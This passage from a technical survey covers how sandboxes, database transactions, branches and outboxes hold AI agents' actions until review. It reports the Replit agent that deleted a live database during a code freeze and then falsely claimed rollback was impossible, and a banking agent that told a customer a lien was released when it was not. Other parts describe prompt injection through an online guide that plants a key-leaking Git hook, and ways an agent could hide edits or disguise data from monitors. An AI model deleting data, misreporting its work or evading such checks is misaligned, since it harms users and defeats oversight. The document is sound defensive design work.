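Sharing also saved memory, but less as the copies diverged. Just after the fork, six copies of the larger design used 72% less memory than six separate sessions. After each copy had run checks and made edits, the saving fell to 34%. With two copies of that design, it fell to 24%, below the 31% to 72% range in the paper's abstract.

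A second test used an automated system that repairs violations of chip design rules. The original version starts a new checking program for each candidate repair, while the modified version forks one that is already running. Over ten rounds, the modified version was 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast on seven small designs and 8.0 to 9.7 times as fast on three larger ones. The longest run fell from 23.7 hours to 2.5 hours. Both versions produced the same verdicts on the repairs.

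Both tests replayed fixed sequences of actions without a language model, so the times exclude model inference. A working agent would gain less overall, especially if the tool itself is slow. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that routing the chip's wires currently takes most of the time in the Innovus system, and forking doesn't speed that up.

TimeTravelContainer is useful for staging because it can hold a copy during a long review. It can pause the copy, or write its private memory to disk and reload it on demand. But Guo and colleagues describe no step that merges a copy's files back into the original, so a harness would have to either continue from the approved copy and discard the others, or transfer the files itself.

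### Requests that leave the sandbox

File branches and forked memory isolate only the changes made inside them. Suppose the test website in one branch connects to the shop's shared database and marks an order as refunded. Aborting the branch restores the files, but the order stays marked as refunded unless the database has its own branch. Three branches using the database at once can also interfere with each other's tests, even though none can see the others' files. Wang and Zheng say that aborting a BranchFS branch doesn't reverse network requests, messages to other programs or actions by devices.

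Forking a live program is also difficult when it has an open connection to an outside service, because both copies may try to use a connection meant for a single client. Dong and colleagues therefore keep connections to the language model in a separate process that DeltaBox doesn't fork. The same arrangement would prevent this conflict with other services, but it wouldn't undo a request that a service had already carried out.

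In 2005, Sun and colleagues let an isolated program send writes to only two kinds of destination outside its environment. One was a program in another isolated environment, and the two environments would then have to commit together. The other was a proxy that would hold the request until commit and answer later reads as though the request had gone through. They built a proxy only for files and left proxies for email and the web as future work.

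A program can do harm by reading files, even if it changes nothing. One-way isolation deliberately lets programs read the real files, and Sun and colleagues state that they were protecting the system's integrity, not its secrets. If an agent reads a password and sends it to a website, the upper layer contains nothing for a reviewer to reject. Leaked secrets made up 17% of the incidents and attacks that Zhong and colleagues classified by type of operation. YoloFS therefore also controls which files an agent may read, and can ask the user before allowing access to a sensitive one. A harness can also cut off the sandbox's network, but then the agent can't download the packages that many coding tasks need.

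### Edits made in the meantime

A developer may edit the original while the agent works on its copy, but OverlayFS doesn't support this. According to Brown, changing the lower layer while the overlay is in use isn't allowed, and the result is undefined. A harness should therefore use a fixed snapshot as the lower layer, not the folder where people are working. BranchFS avoids the problem by making the parent read-only. That is reasonable for a search that lasts a few minutes, but not for a change that waits all afternoon for a reviewer, because developers can't save their work in the meantime.

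The alternative is to let people keep working and check for conflicts at commit. If Sun and colleagues' system finds one, the user can discard the agent's changes, rerun the task from the current files, or merge the versions by hand. Rerunning the task makes sense if the conflicting change was a rare event, though the reviewer must then check the agent's new changes from scratch.

*Aegis OS* (2026), a system for running several coding agents on one project, automates part of the merge. For each file, it compares the version the agent started from, the current version in the real project and the agent's version. If the agent and someone else changed the same lines in incompatible ways, the system cancels the whole commit before changing any real file and reports the numbers of the conflicting lines.

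Edits to different lines can still conflict. One agent may rename a function at the top of a file while another adds a call to the old name further down. A line-by-line merge accepts both, and the program then fails. Aegis OS runs a test command in the agent's copy before committing the changes, and a failure stops the commit. The test catches this kind of conflict only if the copy already includes the other agent's change and the test runs the affected code.

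The comparison can also miss an edit. To save time, Aegis OS skips any file whose size and modification time are the same as at the start, so an agent can hide an edit by keeping the file the same length and resetting its timestamp. The edit then doesn't reach the real project, but the tests ran on a copy that included it, so they may have passed only because of a change that nobody saw. Comparing the contents of every file would catch such edits, but it would require reading the whole project before each commit.

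## How do database transactions and branches hold changes?

A file system branch holds back an agent's edits to files, but a shop keeps its orders and payments in a database, which usually runs as a separate program outside that branch. The database can hold changes itself in a transaction, which keeps them private to one connection, ideally for no more than a few seconds. A database branch can hold them for days in what looks like a second database.

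### The order row inside a transaction

Suppose the shop uses PostgreSQL, a common open-source database, and order 5127 is one row in its orders table. Staging the refund takes four commands.

1. BEGIN opens the transaction.

2. UPDATE changes the row's status from "paid" to "refunded". The database replies that it updated one row.

3. SELECT reads the row back, so that the harness can inspect the new status and anything else that changed.

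4. COMMIT makes the change lasting and visible to everyone, or ROLLBACK discards it.

BEGIN is easy to forget. Without it, according to PostgreSQL's *BEGIN*, each statement runs in its own transaction, which commits as soon as the statement succeeds. The refund would then commit at the second step, and a later ROLLBACK would not undo it. The agent can also end the staging early by sending COMMIT. A ROLLBACK from the agent is risky too, because it closes the transaction and the agent's next update commits immediately. The harness should therefore open and close the transaction itself and refuse any command from the agent that would do either.

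The inspection also has to use the agent's connection because, according to PostgreSQL's tutorial, other transactions cannot see an open transaction's updates until it completes. A reviewer who looks up order 5127 on the shop's usual dashboard will still see it marked "paid", so the harness has to run the queries and show the reviewer the results.

PostgreSQL runs a trigger in the same transaction as the statement that set it off, so the inspection in the third step normally shows what the triggers wrote. But a database's designer can postpone some triggers until the end of the transaction, and the reviewer won't see what those write. The harness can make them run before the inspection with the command SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE.

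### Two versions of one row

PostgreSQL hides the change by keeping two versions of the row. An UPDATE doesn't overwrite the old version. It writes a new one beside it, as CYBERTEC's *idle_in_transaction_session_timeout* (2018) explains, so that other transactions can still see the old data. Each version carries the number of the transaction that created it and, where there is one, the number of the transaction that replaced it. If transaction 412 recorded the customer's payment and the agent's transaction is number 900, the table of orders contains this:

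| Version of order 5127 | Status | Created by | Replaced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | paid | 412 | 900 |
| Second | refunded | 900 | none |

According to Tantor Labs' *Concurrency Control*, every statement reads a snapshot of the data as it stood at some earlier moment. When the shop's dashboard queries the order, PostgreSQL ignores the second version and returns the first, because transaction 900 had not committed at the time of the snapshot. The agent's own connection belongs to transaction 900, so it gets the second version.

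COMMIT records that transaction 900 succeeded, and queries that start afterwards return "refunded". ROLLBACK records that it failed, and queries still return "paid". PostgreSQL doesn't have to rewrite the changed rows in either case, so it can abort a transaction quickly even if the agent changed a million rows.

### What an open transaction costs

The agent's UPDATE also locks the row. Other programs can still read order 5127, but PostgreSQL makes any program that tries to change or delete it wait until the agent's transaction ends. If a warehouse worker scans the returned parcel while the transaction is open, the scanner hangs when it tries to update the order.

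By default, that wait has no limit. PostgreSQL's manual therefore advises against holding transactions open for long periods, such as while an application waits for user input. Staging an agent's work in a transaction also holds it open during waits, because a model may spend half a minute on its next call and a reviewer may be away.

The damage depends on what the agent has locked. A lock on order 5127 inconveniences one customer. If the agent has also added $80 to a row that holds the day's total refunds, every other refund that updates the total has to wait. Many changes to a table's structure block all reads and writes to the table, so an agent that adds a column to the orders table and then pauses for approval could stop the shop from operating.

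Two agents can also block each other. Suppose one has changed order 5127 and tries to change order 5130, while the other has changed 5130 and tries to change 5127. Neither can continue, so PostgreSQL detects the deadlock and aborts one of the transactions. According to its manual, users should not rely on predicting which one. That transaction's agent loses all its staged work, even though it made no error.

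An open transaction also causes old row versions to pile up. PostgreSQL normally removes versions that no transaction needs, a cleanup called vacuuming. According to *All Your GUCs in a Row*, a blog post on PostgreSQL's settings, once an open transaction has written anything, vacuuming cannot remove any row version in that database that became obsolete after the transaction began. A transaction held open while a refund awaits approval can therefore make unrelated tables grow. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, alerts its PostgreSQL customers when a transaction has been idle for more than half an hour.

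PostgreSQL can end such sessions automatically, but the setting for this is off by default, according to postgresqlco.nf's *idle_in_transaction_session_timeout*. With a five-minute limit, the warehouse's scanner would wait at most about five minutes for an agent that had stopped sending commands, but PostgreSQL would discard the staged refund if the reviewer took six minutes.

An open transaction works well for holding a change during the few milliseconds a program needs to check it, but not while the change waits for a person. If a person has to approve the refund, the harness can save a list of the changes, roll back the transaction, and apply the list in a new, short transaction after the approval. The new transaction must first confirm that the order is still marked "paid", because nothing protected the row from other changes in the meantime.

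### What a rollback leaves behind

ROLLBACK restores the order row, but it doesn't undo every change. For example, it doesn't return a number drawn from a sequence, a counter that supplies unique numbers for new rows. Suppose each refund creates a credit note, and the agent's refund draws number 3041. According to PostgreSQL's *Sequence Manipulation Functions*, the database doesn't reclaim the number if the transaction aborts, because other transactions would then have to wait for this one to finish before getting their own numbers. The next credit note will be 3042, leaving a permanent gap at 3041. The gap is harmless unless an auditor expects an unbroken series, in which case the shop should number its credit notes some other way.

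Resetting the counter is more dangerous. An agent tidying up test data might reset the sequence to 1 with the setval function. Other transactions see the new value immediately, before any commit, and a rollback doesn't restore the old one. The shop's next credit notes would then get numbers that older ones already have. If the database requires unique numbers, it would reject the new notes. Otherwise, the shop would have duplicates. Agents that work in staged transactions should not have permission to call setval on live sequences.

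The agent should also avoid using a new number outside the database before the commit. If the database crashes while the transaction is open, the counter may return to its earlier value and issue the same number again. An email that already mentions credit note 3041 could then refer to another customer's refund.

A rollback also can't undo calls to outside services. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, if a statement fails, the effects of its triggers are rolled back too. But the database can only roll back data that it stores, and functions written in some of the languages PostgreSQL supports can send requests over a network. Suppose the shop has a trigger that sends a delivery company a request to cancel the parcel whenever an order becomes "refunded". The trigger fires at the second step, before anyone has inspected the changes. If the harness then rolls back, the order returns to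 "paid", but the delivery company has already cancelled the parcel.

Before an operator relies on rollback, someone should check whether any of the database's functions or triggers contact other systems. It is safer for a trigger to store the request in a table, where it rolls back with the transaction's other changes, and for a separate program to send it after the commit.

### The Replit deletion

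A transaction protects data only from commands that run inside it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, which also hosts the apps its agent writes. According to Lemkin's posts at the time, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had declared a freeze on changes. The agent then told him a rollback was impossible, but he tried Replit's restore function anyway and it worked.

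Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had begun to automatically separate development databases from production databases, the ones an app's users depend on. If the agent had only had credentials for a separate development database, the same command would have deleted test data instead.

Separation doesn't protect production from a change that someone later applies there. An agent might write a command that removes an apparently unused column, and the command might run without trouble on test data where that column is empty. When the owner publishes the new version of the app, the same command deletes real data.

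The restorable copy saved Lemkin's data when the separation that would have prevented the deletion was missing. But if a copy is made at 9:00 and the data is deleted at 11:00, the copy lacks the orders that arrived in between, unless the database also keeps a log of later changes. Restoring the copy also cannot reverse anything that people or programs did because the data was missing. Copies don't help if the agent's credentials can delete them too, which at first seemed to have happened at PocketOS. An operator should also try a restore to find out whether it works, since what the agent told Lemkin about this was false.

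### Branching a database

Test data is often too small or too tidy to expose a mistake, and a full copy of a production database can take hours to make. A database branch avoids both problems by applying copy-on-write to the database's storage. *BRANCHBENCH* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) compares several systems that do this.

Neon, a cloud service based on PostgreSQL, builds branches from the log in which the database records every change. Creating a branch marks a position in the log. The branch shares everything before that position and writes later changes to its own log. The database stores rows in fixed-size pages. When a query needs a page, Neon's storage servers can rebuild it from an earlier copy by replaying the branch's log entries. An update to order 5127 therefore adds a few entries to the branch's own log, and the branch still shares every page it hasn't changed.

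Dolt stores its tables as a tree in which each piece of data has an identifier calculated from its contents. A branch is a pointer to the top of the tree. When the agent changes order 5127, Dolt writes new versions of only the pieces between the top and that row. Matching identifiers mean matching contents, so Dolt can compare two branches quickly by skipping the parts that match. Two other services, Xata and TigerData, share blocks of storage underneath a PostgreSQL database. This requires little change to the database, but a small update may copy a larger block than necessary.

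A branch suits a long review better than a transaction does, mainly because it holds no lock on the live row. The warehouse's scanner can update order 5127 while the refund waits overnight in the branch. A branch also survives a lost connection, and an agent can keep several branches at once. Inside a transaction, an agent can roll back to a savepoint, but this discards everything it did after that savepoint, so it cannot keep two alternatives and compare them.

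*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents on Neon created 20 times more branches than people did and performed 50 times more rollbacks. The paper gives no totals and doesn't explain whether the counts are per user, so the figures are weak evidence of the size of the difference. It is plausible that agents branch and roll back more than people, since an agent that works by trial and error discards most of what it tries.

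### Merging a branch back

Committing a transaction takes a single command, but merging a branch into the live database is harder because the live database has changed since the branch was created. Suppose the shop had 10 lamps in stock when the agent created its branch. The refund returns one lamp, so the branch records 11. Meanwhile the shop sells three, so the live database records 7. The correct stock is 8, which appears in neither version.

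Dolt can do a three-way merge, the same comparison that Aegis OS makes for files. Here the merge finds that both sides changed the same value and reports a conflict. It can't work out the correct stock count from the values alone, because 11 and 7 don't record that one side added a lamp and the other removed three. Someone has to resolve the conflict, and choosing either stored value would leave the count wrong.

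Other conflicts go undetected. While the branch waits, a shop assistant might give the same customer $80 of store credit, which the live database records in a different table. No row has changed on both sides, so the merge succeeds and the customer receives $160. New rows can also conflict. If the branch copied the credit note counter at 3040, the branch and the live database will each assign number 3041 to a different customer's credit note.

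Ang and colleagues found that Dolt was the only production system they examined with built-in operations for comparing and merging. Neon had neither, but a harness that uses it can rerun the branch's commands on the live database in a short transaction. If the command was "add one to the stock", this gives the correct 8. But a command such as "refund every order that is more than ten days late" may select orders the second time that the reviewer never saw. Alternatively, the shop could make the branch its live database, but it would lose the three sales.

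Liu and colleagues expect the problem to grow, because several agents may create branches that have to stay consistent with each other and with the live database. They call for new isolation models but don't supply one. Until someone does, it is sensible to keep branches short-lived and to give each agent different rows to change.

### How current systems performed

BranchBench, a benchmark by Ang and colleagues, simulates five kinds of agent work. Each step creates a branch, changes data in it, runs queries to evaluate the result, and sometimes deletes the branch. The researchers allowed two hours for each workload. They ran Neon through its cloud service and a PostgreSQL-compatible version of Dolt on their own server, and included ordinary PostgreSQL transactions for comparison.

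| Workload | What the agent does | Steps | Neon | Dolt | Ordinary transactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | Adds columns, fills them in and runs tests | 100 | 25 done | completed | unable to run |
| Failure reproduction | Replays past transactions to find the one that caused an error | 10 | completed | completed | completed |
| Data cleaning | Tries different repairs for faulty records | 200 | 26 done | completed | unable to run |
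| Tree search | Explores many sequences of decisions and extends the promising ones | 1,000 | 33 done | 170 done | unable to run |
| Simulation | Plays out 1,000 random futures | 1,000 | 348 done | failed, no count | completed |

No system completed all five. Neon's results mostly reflect its service's limit of 20 live branches at a time, which exists because each branch gets its own computing instance. Dolt has no such limit, but all its branches share one server, and its reads slowed as branches and changes accumulated. Xata and TigerData took so much longer to create branches that the researchers left them out of the detailed comparisons.

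Ordinary transactions completed the simulation, which neither branching system could finish. Transactions could run the two workloads in which the agent deletes each branch right after evaluating it. Staging a single change follows the same pattern if the check is automatic. The agent makes the change, a program inspects it, and the harness commits or discards it. A branch is therefore worth using for the refund only if the decision has to wait.

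The researchers also timed each operation. Neon took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one, partly because it has to start the computing instance and partly because its requests cross a network. Dolt's reads were 5 to 4,000 times slower as its branches filled up, with the largest slowdowns in queries that read a range of rows. Looking up a single row was faster on Dolt, which ran locally. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, gives the whole range of 25 to 1,500 as the slowdown in creating branches, but in the original paper, which is worded more precisely, the larger number applies to switching.

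These ratios matter when an agent needs a thousand branches for one task. When a shop creates one branch for a refund and then waits an hour for a reviewer, even a one-minute branch startup adds little to the delay.

The benchmark also doesn't test the hardest part of staging, which is merging a branch into a database that has changed in the meantime. Its branches all come from one starting state, no other user changes the database during the test, and no step merges a branch back. Dolt's success in the software development workload therefore shows that it could create and test the changes in time, but doesn't show that the shop could have combined them with a day's new orders.

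In the same tests, deleting a branch did not always free its storage. Dolt still held 63.6 MB after the failure reproduction workload, in which the agent had deleted every branch, because it keeps the history of deleted branches. If an agent copies customers' card details into a branch by mistake, deleting the branch may not remove them from the disk. Neon reclaimed the space, but it used 4.0 GB in the software development workload, about 43 times as much as Dolt. Ang and colleagues caution that Neon reported its storage use too infrequently for more than a rough comparison.

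### Code and data that change together

Many tasks change both an app's code and its database. An agent that gives the shop a loyalty scheme might add a column for customers' tiers and edit the website to display them. To test these changes, the harness needs branches of both the files and the database, and it has to connect the test website to the database branch so that the site's writes don't reach the live data.

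The two branches also need separate commits. *Agentic Data Environments* notes that components such as databases and file systems lack a shared transactional boundary, so a crash can leave one committed and the other not. The order of the commits can make that harmless. If the harness adds the column first and then crashes, the old website keeps working and ignores the column. If it publishes the new website first, customers get errors until the column exists. To remove a column, the harness should publish the website that no longer uses it before changing the database.

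## How are messages, payments and other outside effects held until commit?

A branch of the shop's files or database cannot hold back an email, because the mail server is outside the branch, so the system has to stop the request before it leaves. Current agent systems do this with an effect outbox, a queue that stores outgoing requests until commit.

Companies already use a simpler version, the transactional outbox, with ordinary databases. A table stores the request until a separate program sends it after the commit, as recommended earlier for triggers. Mohammadi and colleagues call the outbox the closest production equivalent of Atomix, which also covers emails and physical actions.

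### From the tool call to the queue

Suppose the refund agent has updated order 5127 and now calls the payment tool. The harness writes an outbox entry instead of contacting the payment provider, and returns a "queued" status to the agent. The entry contains the provider as the destination, the payload (return $80 for order 5127) and an idempotency key. The agent then calls the email tool to write to the customer, and the harness adds a second entry. The harness sends both requests if the transaction commits and cancels them if it aborts.

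The stored payload has to be complete and final. According to *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), an approval may release only the exact snapshot that was reviewed, and the agent must have no access to the channel that records the decision. The software released with the paper doesn't yet meet that standard. Its snapshot omits a web request's headers and query parameters (values in the web address), so the approval would not cover an amount given there. It also can't yet send a held request after approval.

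### The stand-in reply

A "queued" reply works only if the agent can continue without the real reply. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) divides effects on this basis. It can stage a file change in a copy, and it can hold a request whose reply would only report success, giving the agent a stand-in reply. But if the agent needs the content of the reply, as when it fetches a web page, the agent has to wait while the system decides whether to allow the request before sending it.

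The refund payment could fall into either group. If the provider's reply only confirms the payment, the harness can queue the request. If the reply contains a reference number that the agent will quote in its email, the number doesn't exist until the payment goes through. The agent could write a placeholder, which the harness fills in before sending the email, much as Terraform marks values it will know only after apply.

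If the agent continues on a stand-in, its next steps may also reveal whether the held effect is harmful. In an example from Hempel and colleagues, an online guide tells an agent to install a Git hook, a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many projects use such hooks, so the request alone isn't enough to decide whether to allow it. KAIROS stages the hook and lets the agent continue. When the agent saves its code, the hook tries to send out a private key. KAIROS blocks the attempt and then discards the hook.

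Hempel and colleagues also tested a strict version of the system that refuses doubtful effects instead of holding them. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes attempts to hijack an agent through outside content, the strict version completed only 42.7% of the harmless tasks. The version that held doubtful effects for a language model to decide on completed 85.1%, about the same as an undefended agent (82.7%). Attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time against the version that held effects, about as often as against the strict version, compared with 47.0% against the undefended agent.

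The stand-in can still mislead the agent. In one case from *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, a customer has repaid a loan and the bank must release its lien, its legal claim on the customer's property. In one attempt, the agent asked another department to sign and send the release, but told the customer that the lien "has been released". In another, it wrote that the lien was "being released", which was accurate. The human reviewer saw both statements, and both went out. To reduce this risk, a harness should reply that a request is waiting and may still be cancelled, not just "success".

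The harness commits the order row before it sends the payment request, so a row marked "refunded" would be wrong for a few seconds, or for much longer if the provider is down. It is safer for the agent to mark the order "refund pending" and for the program that sends the request to change this to "refunded" once the provider confirms.

### What the log should record

The trace now contains calls that haven't happened. It shows a payment request and an email, each with a reply, although neither has left the shop. Each log entry therefore needs a state: staged while the request waits, released once the harness has sent it, or aborted if the harness has cancelled it. For the refund, the log might develop like this:

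| Time | Event | Payment | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | The agent calls both tools and gets "queued" replies | staged | staged |
| 10:05 | The check passes and the harness commits | staged | staged |
| 10:05 | The harness sends the payment request | released | staged |
| 10:06 | The provider confirms the payment | released, confirmed | staged |
| 10:06 | The harness sends the email | released, confirmed | released |

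If the check had failed at 10:05, both entries would read "aborted". *If Agents Were Angels* ends every held call as approved, rejected or expired. The reason for an abort is also worth recording, because an expired request may deserve another look, unlike a rejected one.

"Released" means only that the harness has sent the request. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) separates events in the outside world from what the system has learned about them, and labels that knowledge confirmed, failed or unknown. If the connection drops just after the harness sends a payment request, the accurate entry is "released, outcome unknown".

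The states help only if people read them together with the calls. In its experiments, Atomix logged tool calls and their replies in one file and transaction outcomes in another. Someone who read only the first file would see a reply to every email call but couldn't tell which emails had been sent.

### Why each entry needs a key

When the outcome of a request is unknown, the harness has to decide whether to send it again. *VirtualSet* (2026) notes that an outbox delivers each request at least once, so the receiving service must be able to recognise repeats. It can do this by checking the idempotency key.

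Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested what agents do without an outbox when a request times out. The study covered nine models and 25,930 runs in a sandbox of simulated services, including billing and email. When the request had already taken effect and the agent could check this, the strongest models repeated it in only 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, the same models caused a duplicate in 56% of runs, because they looked for the effect, found nothing and retried before the first request arrived.

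Li proves that checking cannot fully prevent an action from being carried out twice unless there is a known limit on how long a request can be delayed. Suppose a payment request has timed out. If it was lost, the agent must send it again to finish the job. If it is only slow, the agent cannot tell the difference until it arrives. A policy that always finishes the job after a lost request will therefore send a second request when the first is slow enough. Using the same key for both requests removes the problem, because the provider carries out the first request it receives with that key and answers any later one with the original result.

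When Li added key support to every service, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining cases, the agent had either sent the first request without a key or changed the key when it retried. An outbox can prevent both mistakes by creating one key for each refund when it stores the request, then sending that same key with every attempt.

Keys don't help with services that don't support them. The email service in Li's sandbox accepted no key, as is common, so after a timeout the harness must risk sending an email twice or not at all. I would resend a refund notice, because a second copy is only a nuisance, but the harness should not resend an emailed order to a supplier until someone has found out whether the first one arrived.

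### Cordon

Chen and colleagues built Cordon, published in June 2026, to hold a whole task's effects and check them together. It intercepts each tool call after the agent has chosen the arguments but before the tool runs. Then it keeps local changes in a copy, puts outside requests in an outbox, and records how each result led to later ones.

Chen and colleagues call the copy shadow state. For each agent turn, Cordon saves the new versions of changed files in a separate folder and lists which real file each one would replace or delete. When the agent runs a command, Cordon copies the project to a temporary folder, applies the earlier staged changes, runs the command there and records which files it changed. Copying works on macOS and Linux but takes longer for larger projects, unlike the copy-on-write systems described earlier. To save time, the snapshots skip some folders, including Git's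 folder of history and hooks, so the list that Cordon checks may miss changes there.

The lineage graph records how results depend on each other. If the refund agent reads a customer's file that contains card details, summarises it, and uses the summary in an email, the graph links the file to the summary and the summary to the queued email. Cordon can then block the email because it derives from card details, even if the summary doesn't repeat the card number and a filter that searches outgoing messages for card numbers would find nothing.

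Missing links make the graph less reliable. Hempel and colleagues point out that a monitor outside the agent cannot trace a value that the agent deliberately disguises. Chen and colleagues claim that the graph supplies evidence for the check, not that it proves no secret can escape. Their tests don't separately measure how often the graph misses a link.

Cordon's condition for committing a transaction T is:

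commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

The arrow means that a commit requires every condition on its right. E is the set of outside effects, all of which must still be in the outbox. W and D are the local writes and deletions, which Cordon must still be able to reverse. Cₜ combines the user's intent, the agent's permissions and the operator's policy at the time of the commit, and the transaction must satisfy all three. If the shop withdraws the agent's permission to issue refunds while a refund waits, Cordon can no longer commit the refund. A person's approval covers only one action, to one destination, for a limited time.

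Before committing, Cordon saves a manifest, a list of the staged files, the planned deletions and the waiting requests. If the machine crashes, Cordon uses its records to decide how to continue:

| What the records show after a crash | What Cordon does |
|---|---|
| The transaction was ready, but no command had run | Aborts it |
| Some commands had run | Asks a person to review it |
| The check was under way | Runs the check again |
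| The check had passed and the manifest existed | Completes the commit if the staged files still match the manifest, and otherwise rolls back |
| A request was still waiting in the outbox | Keeps it waiting |
| The harness had sent a request | Doesn't resend it without evidence that the first attempt failed |

The last rule favours a missing payment over a double one. If Cordon can't determine what happened, it leaves the case for an audit or later repair.

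### How Cordon performed

In the test described earlier, Cordon stopped the risky effect in all 45 workflows. Chen and colleagues wrote these workflows themselves, combining nine types of existing defence with five types of risk, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. The stand-ins for existing defences failed to stop 31 effects, missing 26 entirely and detecting the other 5 only after they had taken place. In one case, a cleanup command deleted many files inside a folder where the agent was allowed to work. A sandbox would allow this, but Cordon counted the staged deletions and found more than the policy allowed.

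Cordon also undid failed work quickly. Over 15 trials, the median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could resume its task every time. Running Git's reset command and then its clean command took 21.74 milliseconds, and the agent could resume in only 12 trials because Git doesn't restore every change to file permissions. The full cycle, including the failed step and the check afterwards, took longer with Cordon (179 milliseconds against 111) because Cordon does more of its work before a failure.

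Cordon's effect on total time depends on whether the wait for approval is counted. Workflows took 25.55 seconds on average without Cordon and 31.35 seconds, or 22.7% longer, with Cordon when every risky action was approved. They took 21.8% longer when some risky actions were approved and others rejected, and 7.5% less time when all were rejected, because the agent stopped earlier. Excluding the wait for approval, workflows in all three cases were 24.6% to 27.9% faster than those without Cordon.

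Those figures imply that an approval took only about 12 or 13 seconds. If a reviewer took an hour, the difference in computing time would barely be noticeable. The faster runs also can't be used to predict speed on ordinary work, because every workflow contained a risk that could cut it short. On selected tasks from two standard benchmarks, without planted risks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. They scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on τ-bench, and 100% either way on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work.

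### Atomix and its effect classes

Cordon checks whether a task's combined effects are allowed, while Atomix, in its May 2026 version, mainly checks whether they can safely become final while other agents are working. A programmer writes an Atomix adapter for each tool, specifying what the tool reads and changes and which class its effect belongs to.

| Effect class | Example | When the agent calls the tool | On commit | On abort |
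|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Database write, refundable booking | Runs it immediately and returns the real reply | Accepts the result as final | Runs a compensating action |
| Bufferable | Local file write | Stores the change and replies that it is staged | Applies the change | Discards the change |
| Irreversible | Email, money transfer | Holds the call and replies that it is queued | Makes the call | Deletes the held call |
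| Known outcome (optional) | Payment service that recognises repeats | Runs it immediately | Accepts the result as final | Has no special compensating action |

The first row shows a major difference from Cordon. Atomix lets a reversible effect happen before commit, so people outside the system can see it and act on it. If the shop's adapter classes the order update as reversible, a warehouse worker may see "refund pending" and set the parcel aside for a refund that Atomix later aborts. An adapter that holds the change in an open database transaction would avoid this, but would require the locks described earlier.

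*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) counts an effect as reversible only if the system can restore the earlier state by itself from a recent snapshot. A hotel booking that the agent can cancel for a fee would fail this test, but Atomix treats it as reversible with a cost. The stricter definition seems better for deciding what may run before a check, because a cancellation depends on the hotel's cooperation.

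### When Atomix commits

The orchestrator, the program that coordinates the agents, decides when to seal a transaction. If a call tries to add to a sealed transaction, Atomix aborts the transaction.

Sealing doesn't establish that other agents have finished with the same data. For this, Atomix gives each transaction a number, its epoch, that marks its place in the order of work. It also keeps a number for each resource, called the frontier. The orchestrator may advance a resource's frontier to a given number only when every transaction with a lower number that uses the resource has committed or aborted. A sealed transaction T may commit only if:

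frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T read or changed

Here e(T) is the highest epoch among the transaction's recorded reads and effects. Suppose two agents are working on order 5127. The refund has epoch 11. A delivery agent's transaction, meant to email the customer that the parcel will ship tomorrow, has epoch 12. The order's frontier is 11.

1. Both agents read the order while its status is "paid". Atomix notes that they read version 3 of it.

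2. The delivery agent finishes first and the orchestrator seals its transaction. The frontier is 11, which is less than 12, so the transaction must wait and its email stays in the queue.

3. The orchestrator seals the refund. The frontier is 11, which equals the refund's epoch, so Atomix commits it. The payment request leaves, and the order is now at version 4.

4. The orchestrator advances the frontier to 12. The delivery transaction now satisfies the rule, but it relied on version 3. Atomix aborts it, deletes the email and tries again with the current order, which tells the delivery agent about the refund.

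The rule would also apply to any other resource that either transaction used, such as the stock count. Transactions on other orders don't have to wait. But if approving the refund takes an hour, every later transaction on order 5127 waits an hour too.

None of this shows that the refund is right. Mohammadi and colleagues gave Atomix 22 transactions that broke a rule of the task, and it committed all 22. When they added a program that checked each transaction just before commit, Atomix committed none. A shop would have to write such a check for its own refund policy.

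Atomix also cannot release several irreversible requests as a unit. It sends them one after another. If one still fails after a limited number of retries, Atomix stops and records which requests went out. Trofimov and Novikov argue that no program can release such requests as a unit without help from the services themselves.

### How Atomix performed

Atomix and checkpoint replay also tied in a larger comparison at a 10% fault rate, as they did in the 30% comparison described earlier. Of 114 runs with each method, Atomix finished 58.8% cleanly and checkpoint replay 53.5%.

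The large gap between these two and the other methods in the earlier test doesn't hold everywhere, because the benefit depends heavily on which faults occur and how often. On WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, Atomix scored 57.2% at a 30% fault rate, and a method that combined locks with a recovery log scored 48.0%. When faults on the retail tasks came in bursts, at an overall rate of about 12%, even agents with no transaction layer scored 60%, against 67% for Atomix.

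The evidence for holding emails is clearer. Mohammadi and colleagues ran 500 trials in which the transaction aborted, so its email should never have gone out. Atomix leaked none, though the 95% confidence interval for its leak rate extends to 0.74%, or about one in 135. Checkpoint replay leaked 200 emails because it could send them again while repeating the task. A method that sent everything immediately and tried to compensate later leaked 400. Every method delivered all 500 valid emails.

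Two other methods also leaked no email after the researchers wrote code for each to hold it. The result therefore supports holding irreversible requests more than it supports Atomix in particular. Atomix's advantage is that its adapters needed less code, about 17 lines per tool compared with 30 and 50 for the other two.

The prototype handles crashes less completely. The researchers stopped it 50 times at each of four points. It never duplicated an effect, but it lost the effect in all 100 trials where the crash came before the effect ran. A shop using the prototype would need another process to find refunds that had passed the check but never reached the provider.

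### What the systems depend on

An outbox can hold only the requests that pass through it. If the refund agent writes a script that contacts the payment provider directly, the request bypasses Atomix's adapters. Cordon is better protected against this because its sandbox blocks network access by default and sends any permitted traffic through a proxy. Cordon either rejects tools that can't describe their effects or records that they acted outside its control.

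KAIROS intercepts requests at a lower level, the boundary of a small virtual machine in which the agent runs. Every file change or network request has to cross that boundary, whether it comes from a tool or from a script the agent wrote. Interception adds about 1.9 milliseconds to a file operation and 1.2 to a network request. Hempel and colleagues still assume that no other route out exists and that the host machine is secure. There is also less information about a request's purpose at the boundary, where KAIROS detects a request to a web address, while an adapter for the payment tool can identify it as an $80 refund for order 5127.

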